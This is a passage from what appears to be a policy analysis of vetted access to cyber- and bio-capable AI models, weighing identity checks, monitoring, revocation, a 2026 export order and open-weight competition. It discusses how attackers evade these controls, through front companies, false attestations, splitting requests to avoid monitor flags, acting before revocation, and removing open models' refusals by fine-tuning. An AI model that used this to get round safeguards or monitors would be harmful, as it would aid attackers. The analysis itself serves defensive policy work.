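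| Limits on approved users | Little: needs one seat | Some: leaves few seats to resell | Little: a small team is enough | Little: a small team is enough | Some: fewer people to bribe and fewer suspects |
| Phishing-resistant login, short-lived keys | Strong: theft is his likeliest way in | Strong against theft, none against its own front | Little: uses its own account | Some: protects honest firms from its hackers, but not against its front | Little: he holds a valid login |
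| Activity banned in every tier | Strong: extortion and denial of service are common aims | Some: can write the ransom demand elsewhere | Little: spyware needs exploits, which the upper tiers allow | Little: espionage seldom needs banned activity | Some: must disguise his purpose |
| Review with government | Little: other checks already exclude most | Some: police may know the owners | Some: agencies may know the group | Strong against known foreign fronts, little against the reviewer's own contractors | Little: his employer is genuine |
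| Revocation | Strong: cannot easily replace the access | Some: needs another company and more time | Some: may own other companies | Little: has other fronts and keeps finished tools | Strong: may lose his job too |
| Contractual liability | Little: has nothing to pay with | Little: the front has few assets | Some: a lawful firm has assets to lose | Little: courts cannot easily reach it | Some: the employer has reason to supervise him |

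Securing logins and keys probably gives the most protection for the least effort, since several attackers in Anthropic's report relied on stolen keys. These controls do almost nothing to stop a front organisation, because its staff sign in properly with their own hardware keys.

Many of the controls also depend on the customer's honesty. Red Team Access requires company-controlled devices, background checks and restrictions on which outside systems the firm's network can reach, and the applicant attests that it has them. These requirements give an honest firm a useful checklist, but a front company can attest to them falsely.

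Attackers can finish before their access is revoked. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A seven-day key would still be valid long after such an attack ended, so even short-lived keys may not protect the first victim. Human review of an automated flag may also come too late.

Anthropic keeps no logs when organisations with a data retention exemption use the program for internal work. They may have good reasons for the exemption, such as confidential source code. But it makes Anthropic much less likely to trace misuse by an insider, and the employer's own records become the main deterrent.

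### Malicious work that resembles approved work

Monitoring is harder in Red Team Access because requests for working exploits are routine there. In the worked example, 8,100 legitimate users and about 45 malicious ones hold access. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It produces about 41 correct flags and 81 false ones, so about one flag in three is correct. If legitimate work looks so much like an attack that the system wrongly flags 10% of legitimate users, it produces 810 false flags, and only about one flag in 20 is correct. Reviewers who know this will tend to clear flags quickly.

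A patient user can also avoid flags by splitting up the work. The Frontier Model Forum considers intent very hard to detect from requests alone, and suggests that a filter also needs context, such as who is asking and the kind of target.

The most important context is whether the target consented, which the code doesn't show. Anthropic already asks in-house red teams to confirm that they have consent. It could also collect a list of the approved systems and compare it with the addresses in the logs. This would help identify an insider who attacked a system not on the list, though clients may object to telling an AI company which of their systems are being tested. A front could still list a target that another front claims to own.

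Proposals for biology are better in one respect, because they tie approval to narrower work. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello would release the full model only for a specific project, backed by grant documents and a second contact at the institution who knows the plans. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three layers: institutions vouch for their researchers, software screens the genetic sequences a tool produces, and the host monitors use over time for activity that does not fit the declared research. A virologist who declared a vaccine project and started asking about something else would attract attention. Cyber approvals cover a whole profession, so the host has much less to compare a user's behaviour with.

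The method fails when the declared project is itself dangerous. The military institute's grant application in Anthropic's report openly described what the scientists wanted to do, so their later requests would have matched it. Carter and Butchello also consider many monitoring methods underdeveloped. Their interviewees favoured simple ones, such as watching for an unusual number of queries, but these would catch a reseller more easily than a careful scientist.

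### Legitimate users refused or deterred

Each added requirement also burdens people who prevent harm. A security researcher described a case on OpenAI's community forum (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). He had passed the document check, worked for a large company and already had approval from Anthropic, which he said had verified him instantly. OpenAI's system rejected him four or five times. Support staff told him that the program allowed no retries or appeals, although the error page had included an invitation to try again. A colleague on the same team gained access after a few attempts on different devices.

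This is one person's account, and he suspected that an earlier application on behalf of an organisation had confused the system. It still shows that a refusal can have nothing to do with risk. An attacker with several identities could have applied again under another one, which an honest applicant cannot do.

Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly among applicants. The Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, because measures of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One wanted a human to make the decisions. But discretion takes up reviewers' time, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already running late.

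Carter and Butchello suggest another way to limit the damage. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk and require less of the user when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so control after approval partly replaces checks before it. Downloading a level 3 tool requires a verified identity and a reason to use it, while sending it requests over the internet requires only proof of affiliation with a suitable institution. AI developers could apply the same reasoning to independent researchers by approving them on less evidence for closely monitored access, though OpenAI and Anthropic currently limit individuals to the lower tier.

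### The June 2026 directive

The broadest exclusion of 2026 was the US order that barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic announced the order on 12 June and linked it to national security. The order followed an executive order of 2 June and is classified as an export ban by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

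A developer has few alternatives if it receives such an order at short notice. An ordinary account does not show the user's citizenship, and an approved company may employ people of 30 nationalities who share the same systems. Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship, including that of its own staff, before it could safely let any of them continue.

The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. Until then, the order stopped any misuse of the two models that would have gone through Anthropic's own services. It also cut off every defender who relied on them, in the United States and abroad. In the worked example's terms, the pass rate fell to zero for every class, which is the only setting certain to admit no attackers.

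A nationality rule also excludes a British hospital's security team while admitting someone like Vong, the American who let a man in China do his work. A rule aimed at particular institutes or owners would be harder to write and would miss unidentified fronts, but it would exclude few defenders.

### Once open-weight models catch up

All of these controls depend on the attacker needing the restricted model. An attacker could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot revoke access to those copies or read their logs, and the Forum notes that further training on harmful examples can undo the model's built-in refusals. For this reason, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that even hardened guardrails on commercial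 models are not enough.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and measures general capability. The lag for cyber attacks could be longer, because OpenAI trains some of its restricted models specifically for security work. It could also be shorter, because an open model with its refusals removed will attempt tasks that a stronger commercial model declines.

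If open models match restricted ones after about three months, screening delays misuse more than it prevents it. Suppose restricted access is worth $100,000 a year to a ransomware crew. If a free equivalent arrives after three months, that access is worth only $25,000. With a 2% chance of passing, an attempt has an expected value of $500 but costs $1,000, so the crew is better off waiting. A group that set up a company to meet Anthropic's one-year requirement would get an equally capable open model nine months before it could apply.

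Running an open model takes computing power, but this may not stop the groups of most concern. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that weapons work may not need an exceptionally large amount, so some actors could find enough in their own country or smuggle in the chips. Casual misusers are more likely to stay with whatever website is easiest.

In cybersecurity, delaying attackers' access to a model helps if defenders use the time. Three months with a better model than the attackers have could be long enough to find and fix many flaws in browsers and operating systems, which update themselves. It is much too short for hospital equipment and factory controllers that their owners patch every few years, if at all. Wrongly refusing defenders is especially harmful here, because they lose the head start that the vetted tier exists to provide.

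Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Three months would not be enough to develop a vaccine and give it to a population, and the knowledge would remain available afterwards. A group with an open model would still need DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, so identity checks by the companies that sell these things would matter more as checks by AI developers mattered less. The Commission warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional sequence screening, so DNA suppliers would also have to check their customers more closely, which almost none of the 38 companies in Esvelt's test did.
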